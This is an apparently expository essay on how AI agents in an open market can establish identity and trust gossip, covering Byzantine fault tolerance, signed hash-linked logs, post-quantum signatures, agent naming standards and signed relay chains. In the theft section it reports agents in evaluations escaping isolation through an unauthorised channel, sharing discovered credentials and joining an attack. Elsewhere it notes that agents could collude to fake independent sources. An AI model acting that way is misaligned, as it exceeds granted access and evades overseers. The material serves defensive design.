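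Signatures solve this problem. If Cy is honest, Dee can't produce a "trade" verdict with Cy's signature, so Ada can ignore Dee's story. If Cy sent both verdicts, Ada and Dee can show each other the signed originals and see that Cy lied. Any rule they agreed on in advance, such as trading with Bo if verdicts conflict, then gives them the same decision.

For larger groups without signatures, agreement among $n$ agents with up to $m$ liars requires

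$$n \geq 3m+1.$$

The proof reduces the general case to the case of three agents. If $3m$ agents could withstand $m$ liars, three agents could each simulate $m$ of them and so withstand one liar, which is impossible. A market of 100 agents can therefore withstand 33 liars but not 34.

Four agents can cope with one liar by comparing reports. Cy sends its verdict to the three others, each of them tells the other two what it heard, and each accepts the majority of its three reports. If one recipient lies, the other two still have two correct reports each. If Cy lies, the three recipients are all honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

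Signatures make agreement possible with any number of liars. Each agent that receives a new verdict signs it and sends it to everyone who hasn't signed it yet. A verdict that arrives in the last round carries Cy's signature and those of $m$ others. At most $m$ of these $m+1$ signers are liars, so at least one is honest and has already sent the verdict to everyone. So all honest agents end up with the same set of verdicts.

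Signatures don't reduce the maximum number of messages these algorithms send, which is $(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-m-1)$. For $n = 100$ agents, that is about 90 million with $m = 3$ liars and about $10^{65}$ with $m = 33$. Later algorithms need far fewer messages.

Dolev (1982) proved in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that the number of liars must also be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. Tolerating one liar therefore requires a connectivity of at least 3, so that any two agents have three separate routes between them and the liar can corrupt only one. A ring has a connectivity of 2, so Ada could receive a different version from each side and not know which one the liar had changed.

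With signatures, liars can withhold messages but not alter them, so honest agents only need a path to one another through other honest agents. With one liar, this condition is the 2-connectedness that Wolitzky requires for cheap talk, so a ring is enough but a star isn't.

These results also rest on assumptions that an open market may not meet. Agents must be able to detect when a message has failed to arrive, which requires a known limit on delays and clocks that roughly agree. Above all, everyone needs the same list of participants and their keys. The limit of 33 liars is meaningless if one party can add agents at will. If Cy has given Ada one public key and Dee another, its two contradictory verdicts will carry different keys, and nothing will show that the same agent signed both.

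### Catching equivocation

Ada rarely needs the whole market to agree before she acts. It takes less work to let agents talk freely and compare signed messages afterwards. If Cy states in one signed message that order 81 arrived and in another that it didn't, anyone who holds both can prove the contradiction. Most equivocation is less clear-cut. If Cy tells Ada that Bo is unreliable and tells Dee that Bo is reliable, it can claim that it changed its mind in between.

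A hash-linked log rules this excuse out. Cy numbers its statements and computes for each a hash that also covers the previous one:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, k, m_k),$$

where $m_k$ is statement number $k$ and $H$ the hash function. It signs $k$ and $h_k$ with every message. If entry 7 is "unreliable" in Ada's copy and "reliable" in Dee's, Cy has signed two different hashes for number 7, which proves equivocation whatever the entries mean. All later hashes depend on entry 7, so Cy can't merge the two histories again. Ada and Dee need not even hold the same entry. If Ada has signed hash 12 and Dee has signed hash 15, they can ask Cy for entries 13 to 15 and check that these lead from one hash to the other.

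PeerReview, a system that Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel presented in 2007, uses such logs to detect misbehaving computers in a network. Computers pass on the signed hashes they receive, and assigned witnesses rerun each computer's program on its logged inputs to check its behavior. This works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input, and language models usually don't. A computer that doesn't hand over its log comes under suspicion, but this doesn't prove that it misbehaved, because a broken connection would look the same.

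To check an old entry in a hash chain, Ada must go through every later entry until she reaches a hash she already trusts. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, is left. The keeper signs the root and the number of entries. To prove that entry 7 is among eight, the keeper supplies the hash of entry 8, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the combined hash of entries 1 to 4. Ada combines these with the hash of entry 7 and compares the result with the root. An inclusion proof like this needs 20 hashes for a million entries. PCM messages with one claim had a median size of 4 to 6 kilobytes, and Ghosh found that checking a message took about a millisecond.

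Certificate Transparency introduced logs of this kind to record the certificates that tie websites to their keys. A log's keeper can still maintain two trees and show Ada one and Dee the other. To prevent this, outside witnesses co-sign a tree's root only if the tree is consistent with every tree they have seen from that log.

How many witnesses must sign depends on how many may be dishonest. Suppose there are $w$ witnesses, up to $f$ of them will sign anything, and Ada and Dee each require $k$ signatures. Their two sets of signers share at least $2k-w$ witnesses. If $2k-w > f$, at least one shared signer is honest, and both roots belong to the same history. But dishonest witnesses may also refuse to sign, so Ada can't require more than $w-f$ signatures. Together, these conditions require $w \geq 3f+1$. For example, withstanding one dishonest witness takes at least four witnesses, and with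 four, Ada must require three signatures. This is the same bound as earlier, and it applies here because Ada doesn't wait to hear from every witness.

Ada also has to know that Cy doesn't run the witnesses. Even with honest witnesses, an inclusion proof shows only that Cy entered a complaint, and Cy may have withdrawn it in a later entry. In Ghosh's tests, every false claim that PCM accepted relied on a genuine record of something that a later event had undone.

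Proof of equivocation also does little good if nobody can punish the culprit. If a Certificate Transparency log equivocates, browser makers can stop accepting it, which makes it useless. In the market, Ada can send Cy's two signed hashes to everyone, and each agent can check them without trusting her. Cy is almost certain to be caught wherever the proof arrives. But this deters Cy only if it has trade to lose, and an agent with few customers that can return under a new key has almost none. The proof may also come too late for Ada, who may already have turned down a good offer from Bo, and nobody can order Cy to compensate Ada or Bo.

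### Records that must stay checkable for years

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Because the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that agents use today. The companies described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027.

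Those signatures were due for replacement anyway. Regenscheid (2026), in slides on the plans of the US standards agency NIST, lists RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA as vulnerable to quantum computers. PCM uses Ed25519, a form of EdDSA. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage such methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST promised a faster timetable but gave no new dates.

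Old records are vulnerable to what *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC* calls "Trust Now, Forge Later". Someone who learns to forge Cy's signature in 2032 could write a complaint about Bo and date it 2026. The forger could also create two conflicting versions of entry 7 and use them as false proof that Cy equivocated. Once such forgery is possible, Cy could also dismiss genuine records as fake.

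In *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, a mailing-list discussion about an encryption program, Hansen (2026) doubts that backdated contracts are a serious threat. Hansen's reason is that a defendant would tell the court that anyone can now forge the old signature, and would ask for a search of the other side's computers. But the market has no court to order a search, and a guilty agent could make the same argument as an innocent one.

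Agents can protect old records if they act before forgery becomes possible. CENSUS's *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* describes a method, standardised in 2007, in which one timestamp covers a hash tree of many documents. Someone has to create the timestamp while the old signatures are still trustworthy and renew it as algorithms weaken. In the market, witnesses could do this by signing the root of Cy's log with a post-quantum scheme. This would show that every entry under that root existed when they signed it, even if Cy's old signature later becomes easy to forge. The method can't protect a complaint that Cy sent privately and nobody logged.

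The new signatures are larger. Regenscheid gives a size of 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, a version of one of the new standards, while an Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes. If seven agents sign a verdict in turn, their signatures total 448 bytes with Ed25519 and nearly 17,000 with ML-DSA-44.

Researchers have also had less time to look for flaws in the new schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system uses. On 30 November, the company published a new approach to the mathematics behind ML-DSA. This is not a practical attack, but Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. The same article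 quotes the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who advises combining several systems. If Cy signs every entry with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA, and Ada requires both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes to fool her. Agents that haven't upgraded can still check the Ed25519 signature, which helps in a market where no operator can set a date for the switch.

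## Linking a key to an agent without a central issuer

If the signature on Cy's complaint is valid, Ada knows which key was used to sign it. If she received a sound warning signed with the same key last month, she can recognise the key without anyone's help. But to learn which program holds the key, or which company that program acts for, she has to trust what someone tells her. The available methods differ mainly in whom she has to trust.

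### Names made from keys

Cy can hash its public key and use the result as its name. Ada hashes the key that came with the message, checks that the result matches the name, and then verifies the signature. Nobody issues the name or can withdraw it, so Ada has to trust only the cryptography, not a central authority.

Such names are long and easy to confuse. If Ada compares only the first eight characters of a hexadecimal name, a forger needs about $16^8$, or 4 billion, attempts to find a key that matches, which an ordinary computer can make within a day. Each name is also tied to a single key, so if a thief copies Cy's private key, Cy can't change keys without losing its name and the reputation attached to it.

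Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can avoid this problem. Most DIDs lead to a document that lists the holder's current keys, so the holder can replace a key and keep the name. Who controls the document depends on the type of DID. A did:web document is a file on a website, so whoever runs the site can change the keys. A did:ethr identifier relies on entries on the Ethereum blockchain. A did:key identifier encodes a single key, so changing the key means changing the identifier.

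A DID alone doesn't show whom Cy works for, but a verifiable credential can. This is an attestation in a standard format, signed by an issuer such as a bank, about the holder of a DID. Ada checks the issuer's signature, has Cy prove that it holds the DID's private key, and checks that the credential is still in force. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank compares a credential to a sealed letter of authority, which a recipient can check even offline.

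The issuer is then Ada's trust root. Indicio, a company that sells credential technology, wants to bind each agent to a credential that a government or bank has issued to the agent's user, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. If every seller in the market accepted only credentials from the same five banks, those banks would decide who could trade, even though they took no part in individual checks.

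### A web of trust

In the web of trust that Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues chose, participants sign the keys of others they have checked. Ada accepts Cy's key if she finds a chain of signatures from her own key to Cy's. Her trust roots are her own key and her judgement of who signs carefully. By default, GnuPG accepts a key signed by one person the user fully trusts, or by three the user partly trusts.

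A chain of signatures becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each signer is right nine times in ten, a chain of four signatures is sound with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. If Ada finds two such chains with no signer in common, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one is sound is $1-(1-0.66)^2 \approx 0.88$.

People built webs of trust by meeting and checking each other's passports, and agents have no obvious equivalent. Dee can honestly vouch that the holder of Cy's key paid for data in March and again in May, but has probably never seen evidence of who owns Cy. Among agents, a web of trust is therefore better at confirming an agent's track record than at identifying its principal.

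### Domain names, certificates and logs

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties keys to internet domain names. For example, it could tie a key to cy.example.com, a domain owned by Cy's company. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The company asks a registration authority to register version 1.0.0 of Cy.
2. The authority sets a challenge that only someone in control of the domain can meet, such as publishing a given value in its DNS records. DNS is the system that translates domain names into network addresses.
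3. The company gets two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate for the domain, and the other ties a key to the name ans://v1.0.0.cy.example.com.
4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a Merkle tree like those described above.
5. The company publishes DNS records that point to the log entry.

Ada can choose how much to check. At the "Bronze" level she checks only the website certificate. At "Silver" she also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records, and at "Gold" she verifies the log entry too. At Silver and Gold, a forger who tricks one certificate authority still has to get past the other checks.

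This reintroduces a good deal of central authority. A domain registry can withdraw the name, and Ada has to trust certificate authorities, the registration authority and the log's operator. Courtney and colleagues call the registration authority and the log "chokepoints" and concede that if one company runs both, an intruder there could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash on a public ledger. This exposes later changes to the log, but an operator could still enter a false registration and publish the root that includes it. They also want many competing registration authorities, which they list as future work.

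A domain name may not identify the right company, either. Courtney and colleagues open with a fraudster who registers a look-alike of a supplier's domain and gets a valid certificate. But basic ANS registration also requires only control of a domain, and proof of the organisation behind it is optional. The fraudster could register the look-alike in ANS and pass all three levels. Ada would catch this only if she already knew the supplier's real domain or asked for the optional proof.

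Two agents registered with ANS can prove their identities to each other when they connect, but the draft's list of signed items covers log records and revocation requests, not what agents tell each other. So Ada can't prove to Dee that a complaint came from Cy unless Cy also signs the complaint.

### Blockchain registries

A blockchain is a single record that many computers maintain jointly, and it can hold a registry listing each agent's current key. ERC-8004, for example, is an open registry of agents that issues each identity as a transferable token. Ada checks that the key on Cy's message matches the one in Cy's entry. Everyone reads the same entry, so Cy can't hide contradictory verdicts by giving Ada one key and Dee another under the same name.

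Her trust roots are the computers that maintain the chain, the registry's program and anyone who can change that program. If she reads the chain through a hosting company, she also trusts that company's answers. No office approves applicants, so nobody checks what they write, and an entry called "Bo" proves only that someone paid to create it.

### What "the same agent" means

A reliable link between a key and a name doesn't stop the agent behind them from changing. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* calls it "identity drift" when an agent's capabilities change but others' trust in it doesn't. The article also notes that people can copy agents in large numbers. If a thousand copies of Cy share a key, they share a reputation, and a bad instruction to one copy damages that reputation for all of them. If each copy has its own key, Ada may never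 deal with the same key twice.

An agent's reputation helps predict its conduct only if its model and prompt stay roughly the same. Reputation also deters cheating through the fear of losing trade, but only if whoever controls the agent now will bear the loss. After a model update under the same owner, Cy's record is a poorer guide to how well Cy works, but the owner still has a reputation to protect. After a sale, Cy may be as competent as ever but have new reasons to lie about Bo.

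The table shows how the April 2026 draft of ANS deals with such changes. The last column is an inference from its rules.

| What changes | What ANS provides | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model, code or settings | A new version number and certificate; reputation can follow the domain | A change the operator doesn't declare |
| Owner of the domain | Checks at each renewal and new version, monitoring of ownership records, revocation of the old entry | A sale between checks, if the ownership records hide the owner |
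| Owner of the company | Nothing specific | The whole sale, since the domain and legal entity stay the same |
| Client of a shared platform | An optional company number and signed authorisation | Any client, if the platform supplies neither |

Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, gives the example of a supplier that secretly buys the purchasing agent a customer relies on, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine writes that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. However, the ANS draft offers proof only of which version the operator declared and when, and leaves proof of what is actually running to future work. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS.

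Agents that serve several principals cause a further problem. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells an example from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, about an assistant named Ezra who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Gossip about a shared agent would also lock out its innocent principals.

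### Theft, revocation and delegation

A thief with Cy's private key can sign complaints that look exactly like Cy's own, and the thief may be an agent. The Kantara article describes an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up an unauthorised channel and that around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents discovered working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another.

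Once Cy notices a theft, it has to get other agents to reject the key. In ANS, a revoked certificate should appear in the official lists within five minutes. Without an authority to keep such lists, the revocation has to spread by gossip, and any agent it doesn't reach will keep believing the thief.

The thief may also try to take over Cy's name by signing a notice that moves the name to a new key. Cy can prevent this with pre-rotation: it publishes the hash of its next public key in advance and keeps the matching private key offline. Other agents accept a new key only if it matches that hash, so a thief who copied only the current key can't supply one.

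Agents also need a rule for statements Cy signed before the theft. ANS applies a strict rule to registration authorities' keys, under which old signatures stay valid if a key expires but not if someone revokes it. If the same rule applied to gossip, a liar could cancel every statement it had signed by reporting its own key stolen. A better rule would keep the statements that independent witnesses had logged before the theft.

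Delegation lets one party legitimately act in another's name. Cy's principal signs a statement that Cy's key may act for it, for certain purposes and until a set date. If Cy passes part of a task to a helper agent, it signs a similar statement for the helper's key. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft standard, recommends that each step be able to narrow the authority but not widen it. It also notes that a company receiving a chain of these statements must judge authority issued under another company's trust root, usually without any agreement between the two.

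Eichholtzer lists what a grant should record, including the permitted acts, their limits and whether the holder can delegate further. Complaints about third parties would need their own entry. If the principal authorised Cy only to buy data, the principal could disown Cy's accusation against Bo, and Ada would have only a program's claim to rely on.

### Selling a good name

An owner can also sell a key. Steven Tadelis modelled a similar trade, in firms' names, in *What's in a Name?* (1999). Firms in the model are good or bad, a firm's only asset is its name, and customers can't see when a name is sold. Names with a good record sell because customers pay more to firms that hold them. Tadelis proved that there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would pay the higher price to any firm that held such a name, so a bad firm could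 buy one and charge that price too. A bad firm may gain more from buying a good name, because a good firm can also earn a good record through its own work.

One benefit of a possible sale is that it can give Bo a reason to deliver its last order before closing down. Bo would normally have no such reason, but it does if a complaint would reach buyers before the sale and lower the price of its name by more than delivery costs.

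How an agent is identified affects how easily its name can be sold. The seller of a bare key can keep a copy, so buyers can't be sure they are the only holder, which should discourage such sales. A token in a blockchain registry passes completely to the buyer, so it is easier to sell, but the transfer is public. Ada could then give less weight to reports from before the transfer. She still wouldn't notice if the company that owns the token were sold.

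### Standards in late 2026

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google started, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills and where to reach it. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, operators may sign the cards, and clients should verify any signature. Clients also need their own policy on which signers to accept and how to handle revoked keys.

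The header of the signature on an agent's card can give the address where the public key is stored, as an article from the Agentic AI Foundation explains, but an impostor can give its own address there. Some software publishes the keys alongside the card, as in Bernstein's *A2A v1.0*, so an intruder who replaces the card may be able to replace the keys too. In that case, the signature mainly helps a client that remembers the key from an earlier visit or received the card from someone else. The signature covers only the agent's description of itself, not its gossip.

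ANS became a Linux Foundation project in 2026, but its specifications are still drafts, according to the project's page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. Courtney and colleagues submitted their draft independently to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and doing so doesn't imply the IETF's approval.

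The IETF itself is at an earlier stage. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that two working groups at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco discussed how to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Another session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing agents' actions back through chains of delegation. The IETF had declined an earlier request for this session in July. The IETF agenda ruled out presentations of solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss what a future working group should cover.

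China has moved faster, but with a central issuer. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part standard that the ministry had more than 70 companies help write. Registration providers verify each agent, give it a unique identity code and issue its credentials, which they can later suspend or revoke. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The standard is guidance for now, but SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that regulators plan to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. In such a system, Ada would know which registered agent Cy was, but the providers could remove either of them from the market.

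Some organizations use simpler measures. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves with a short text in their web requests, though any program can copy such a text. It blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, which doesn't send one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. A W3C community group that was reviewing a proposal for agent identity banned agents from its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to a person, according to the minutes in W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

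### The privacy objection

Identity Digital (2026), which runs domain registries, argues for a lasting identifier that binds each agent to a verifiable owner. The company has an interest in selling domain names, but its argument doesn't depend on that. Without a lasting identifier, an agent has no reputation to lose, and its victims have nobody to hold liable if they can't find its owner.

Flanagan accepts that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but warns that lasting identifiers could let services link everything a person does through their agents. An agent's requests can also reveal a person's purposes. An observer learns much less from someone's visits to airline websites than from an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition and allows for a job interview the employer doesn't know about. Gossip spreads such details further. Cy's complaint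 about order 81 reveals to the whole market what Cy's principal was buying, and from whom.

Using one key throughout this market and nowhere else is a better compromise for Cy than using a different key with each trading partner. Separate keys would prevent anyone from linking Cy's trades, but they would also make Dee's good experience with Cy useless to Ada, and gossip about Cy would have no lasting name to refer to. A single market key lets Cy build a reputation among the 100 agents without linking that reputation to what its principal does elsewhere. However, Ada can't tell whether Cy's principal also holds other keys in the market, or whether Cy is a banned agent under a new name.

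Credentials with selective disclosure let Cy reveal a little more. The issuer hashes each fact separately, adding a random number so that nobody can guess the fact from its hash, and signs the hashes. Cy can then reveal only the facts it chooses, for instance that it works for a registered company but not which one. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, applies this method to Agent Cards. But the hashes and the issuer's signature are the same each time Cy shows the credential, so Ada and Dee could compare them and tell that they had dealt with the same agent. To prevent that, Cy needs a fresh copy from the issuer for each recipient.

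Indicio objects to central lists because the company that runs one sees every transaction it is asked about. ANS can avoid this if an agent carries its own proof from the log, since Ada can then verify it without contacting the operator. But anyone can read the log of a public ANS and nobody can delete from it, so it permanently records when each agent appeared, changed version and shut down.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, propose graduated levels of identification so that websites do not have to identify every user. Ada could similarly make small trades with an agent she knows only by its key, and ask for a credential before she pays for an expensive data set.

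## Tracing relayed gossip and checking what it claims

Many reports will reach Ada through other agents. Suppose Cy, the buyer, signs the statement "Bo delivered order 81 nine days late" and sends it to Dee. Dee shortens it to "Bo was late with an order". Eli turns this into "Bo's deliveries are unreliable", Fay changes that to "buyers can't count on Bo to deliver", and Gus finally tells Ada that Bo takes payment and doesn't deliver. Each of the four relays changed the text only a little and may have meant no harm.

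The message Ada receives carries only Gus's signature, which shows that someone with Gus's key wrote the last sentence. Gus could have invented the story and signed the same sentence, so Ada can't tell whether Cy, or anyone else, ever complained.

### Signing every link

The simplest remedy is for relays to forward Cy's signed text unchanged and keep their comments separate. Ada can then check Cy's signature herself. But agents often translate reports, merge several into one or shorten them to save space, and Cy's signature then no longer matches the text.

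A relay that rewrites a report can instead sign its own version together with a hash of what it received:

$$L_0 = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{Cy}}(m_0), \qquad L_i = \mathrm{Sign}_i\big(m_i, H(L_{i-1})\big).$$

Here $m_0$ is Cy's text, $m_i$ is the version by relay number $i$, and each link $L$ is a text and its signature. If every relay also passes on the earlier links, Ada can check five signatures and four hashes, then read the five texts in order. She will see that Cy complained about one late order and that Eli turned this into a complaint about a general failing. For short messages this takes little space, since five Ed25519 signatures take up 320 bytes.

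Relays can save space by sending only the hash of the previous link, but Ada then has to ask someone for the earlier texts. If nobody still has Cy's statement, she can't recover it from the hash. Habiba and Khan suggest adding "source-chained digests" of this kind to gossip among AI agents but don't work out a design.

If Ada receives a hash but can't get the link it refers to, she knows that something is missing. She should then treat the report as the word of the first agent after the gap. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether agents notice broken signature chains and then refuse the information or warn their users.

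Checking signatures doesn't reveal every gap in the chain. If Fay has Cy's original link, it can attach its own version directly to that link and leave out Dee and Eli, and every signature will still be valid. To prevent this, each sender can name the next recipient in the text it signs. Fay then can't extend a link that Cy addressed to Dee unless Dee helps.

Eli could also discard everything it received and present the complaint as its own. The chain would then start with Eli, and Ada would at least know whom to hold responsible. Cy may never have bought anything from Bo and may be repeating an unsigned rumour. A complete chain identifies the first agent that signed the report, which may not have witnessed the event.

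### What paraphrasing does to a claim

Experiments with language models suggest that the changes in the example are realistic. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims through five models in turn, using claims that a fact-checking data set lists as neither supported nor contradicted by the available evidence. Each model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but received nothing it could use to verify the claim.

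After passing through five different models, 31 per cent of the claims kept their original meaning. Another 29 per cent had gained extra information, and 21 per cent contradicted the original. Unsupported detail rose from 6 per cent of each text after the first model to 59 per cent after the fifth. When the same model did all five steps, 63 per cent of claims kept their meaning.

More than half of the loss in the mixed chain happened at the step where Mistral 7B took over. Cao and Dou tested the models in only one order, so they can't tell whether the cause was Mistral or its position in the chain. All five models were small enough to run locally, and larger ones may paraphrase more faithfully.

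In a second version, each model also received a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and history. With this record, 96 per cent of claims kept their meaning through the mixed chain. The record may not fully explain this result, because this version also asked for the claim as a separate field in a structured reply, which may have encouraged models to copy it. The experiment did not check whether claims were true, so a false claim with a complete record would also have been preserved.

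The models didn't always reproduce the complete record, and Mistral did so in only 65 per cent of cases. In the market, ordinary software should therefore copy the signed links, and the language model should only read them.

Paraphrasing can also change how certain a claim sounds. In tests reported in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), medical texts sounded more certain with each paraphrase. In scientific texts, certainty shifted in both directions, mostly at the first paraphrase. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that summaries and stored notes often keep a claim but drop the label marking it as unverified. If Cy writes that Bo's file "may be incomplete", Ada could easily hear that it is incomplete.

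A polished report is no safer to trust. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people found texts that had gone through 100 retellings by AI agents more credible than the originals, although the facts had degraded.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that longer chains distort the text more, and that adding languages or models often makes this worse. Prompts that forbid changes reduce the distortion, and so does lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. But no setting removed it, so Ada still needs the original text.

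### Waiting for several confirmations

Ada could also wait until several agents tell her the same thing. Habiba and Khan propose that an agent believe a piece of gossip only after hearing it from $k$ different peers. They reason that many agents will report a real event, but nobody will confirm a lone liar's story.

Malkhi, Mansour and Reiter, in *On Diffusing Updates in a Byzantine Environment*, worked out when agents can safely accept relayed news. They assume that fewer than $t$ agents are dishonest and that at least $t$ honest agents get the news directly from its source. Every other honest agent accepts the news, and starts passing it on, only after receiving it from $t$ different agents. A false story can't spread among honest agents because the first of them to accept it would need copies from $t$ dishonest agents, but there are fewer than $t$.

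The rule slows gossip down. Suppose $t = 5$, five honest agents start with the news, and each agent that has accepted it sends one message per round. According to the proof by Malkhi and colleagues, the number of agents that have accepted it can grow by at most a fifth per round. In the market of 100 agents, the news takes at least 17 rounds to reach everyone, compared with at least 5 if agents believe the first message they get.

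A bigger problem is that most complaints have too few witnesses. Only Cy and Bo know what happened to order 81. If honest agents wait for even two confirmations before they pass on Cy's complaint, and Bo stays silent, the complaint never gets past the agents Cy tells directly. The rule works better when many agents can see the event, such as a seller going offline, or when a seller has cheated many buyers.

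If agents relay gossip as soon as they hear it, more of it gets through, but the protection disappears. Cy can tell Dee, Eli and Fay that Bo cheats, and all three can tell Ada. She has then heard it from three different peers, as Habiba and Khan require, but all three are only repeating what Cy said.

The difference is large. Suppose each chain of relays gives Ada a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. If she has three independent chains, all three are wrong with probability

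$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8 per cent. If the three are copies of one chain, they are all wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the second and third add nothing.

Chains that share only their source are not much better than copies. Suppose Cy is wrong 10 per cent of the time and each of the three routes from Cy to Ada introduces an error in 11 per cent of the remaining cases. Each chain is then wrong about 20 per cent of the time, and all three are wrong together about 10 per cent of the time, because extra routes cannot correct Cy's own mistakes.

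Ada also shouldn't read 0.8 per cent as the chance that Bo is innocent. That depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 5 per cent of sellers cheat, and each chain accuses 80 per cent of the cheats and 20 per cent of the honest sellers. If three independent chains accuse Bo, the probability that Bo cheats is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8^3}{0.05 \times 0.8^3 + 0.95 \times 0.2^3} \approx 0.77.$$

With three copies of one chain, it is only 0.17. Ada would be right to avoid Bo in the first case, but would probably be turning down an honest seller in the second.

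*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who don't allow for repetition in what they hear. In this model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

Agents that average opinions, like those in Wu's simulation, can have the same problem. Suppose Cy talks to four agents that talk only to Cy, and all five repeatedly average their own opinion with those they hear. They end up agreeing on a value in which Cy's initial opinion has a weight of 5/13, or 38 per cent. If all five were equally well informed, it should have a weight of 20 per cent.

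Signed chains let Ada correct for repetition. She can group the reports by their first link and count each group as one witness. She can then look for reports that also share no relay, so that one careless or dishonest relay can't have affected two of them. Reiter and Stubblebine (1998), in *Resilient authentication using path independence*, studied a related problem, in which a user authenticates a channel through several paths of intermediaries. They give evidence that no efficient method always finds the largest set of independent paths, and propose approximations. Ada may not need an approximation, because 20 chains have only about a million possible combinations to check.

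Separate routes also help Ada establish what Cy said if relays don't sign messages, as in the Byzantine generals problem. If up to $f$ agents are dishonest, Ada needs $2f+1$ routes with no relay in common, a classic requirement that Dolev, Liba and Schiller restate in *Self-Stabilizing Byzantine Resilient Topology Discovery and Message Delivery*. More routes don't help Ada check whether Cy's claim is true, because Cy is still the only witness.

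Chains with different first signers can also share an unrecorded origin. Cy and Dee may have read the same post and each signed its contents as their own knowledge. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents might collude to produce content that seems to come from several independent sources.

### Grading the agents in a chain

Muslim scholars faced a similar problem after Muhammad died in 632. Reports of what he had said, called hadith, spread through longer and longer chains of narrators, some of whom made mistakes or invented things. Scholars recorded the chain behind each report and kept biographical files on the narrators. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts their method to AI systems in which several programs extract, summarise and pass on facts.

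Every claim in the system carries the full chain of narrators it came through. A narrator can be a source, a program, a model or a person. A register grades each narrator as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, with a separate grade for each subject, since a model that is good with dates may be bad with equations. A new version of a model starts without a grade.

The chain gets the grade of its worst narrator, because a good summary can't restore what a bad extraction lost. If a step is missing, the chain counts as weak however good the other steps are. A second chain with no narrator in common can raise the grade if at least one supporting chain meets a minimum standard. Hadith scholars looked for a narrator shared by chains that seemed separate, and Raja's program similarly checks whether two chains share a model family or an original source.

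The system checks content separately, by comparing each claim with its existing knowledge. The result can be consistent, contradictory, or inconclusive. If a claim with a reliable chain contradicts existing knowledge, the system sends it to a human reviewer. If a claim is consistent but has a weak chain, the system holds it until another chain supports it.

Two statements that contradict each other can both be correct under different conditions. This was true of all 19 contradictions that Raja's prototype found in an early trial on physics textbooks. Likewise, two buyers who disagree about whether Bo delivers on time could both be right if Bo delivers small data sets on time and large ones late.

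Grading a chain by its worst narrator ignores its length. If five narrators are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain passes a claim on without error only 77 per cent of the time. Under Raja's rule, the chain would still count as reliable if each narrator were graded reliable. Ada should therefore prefer short chains to long ones with the same grade.

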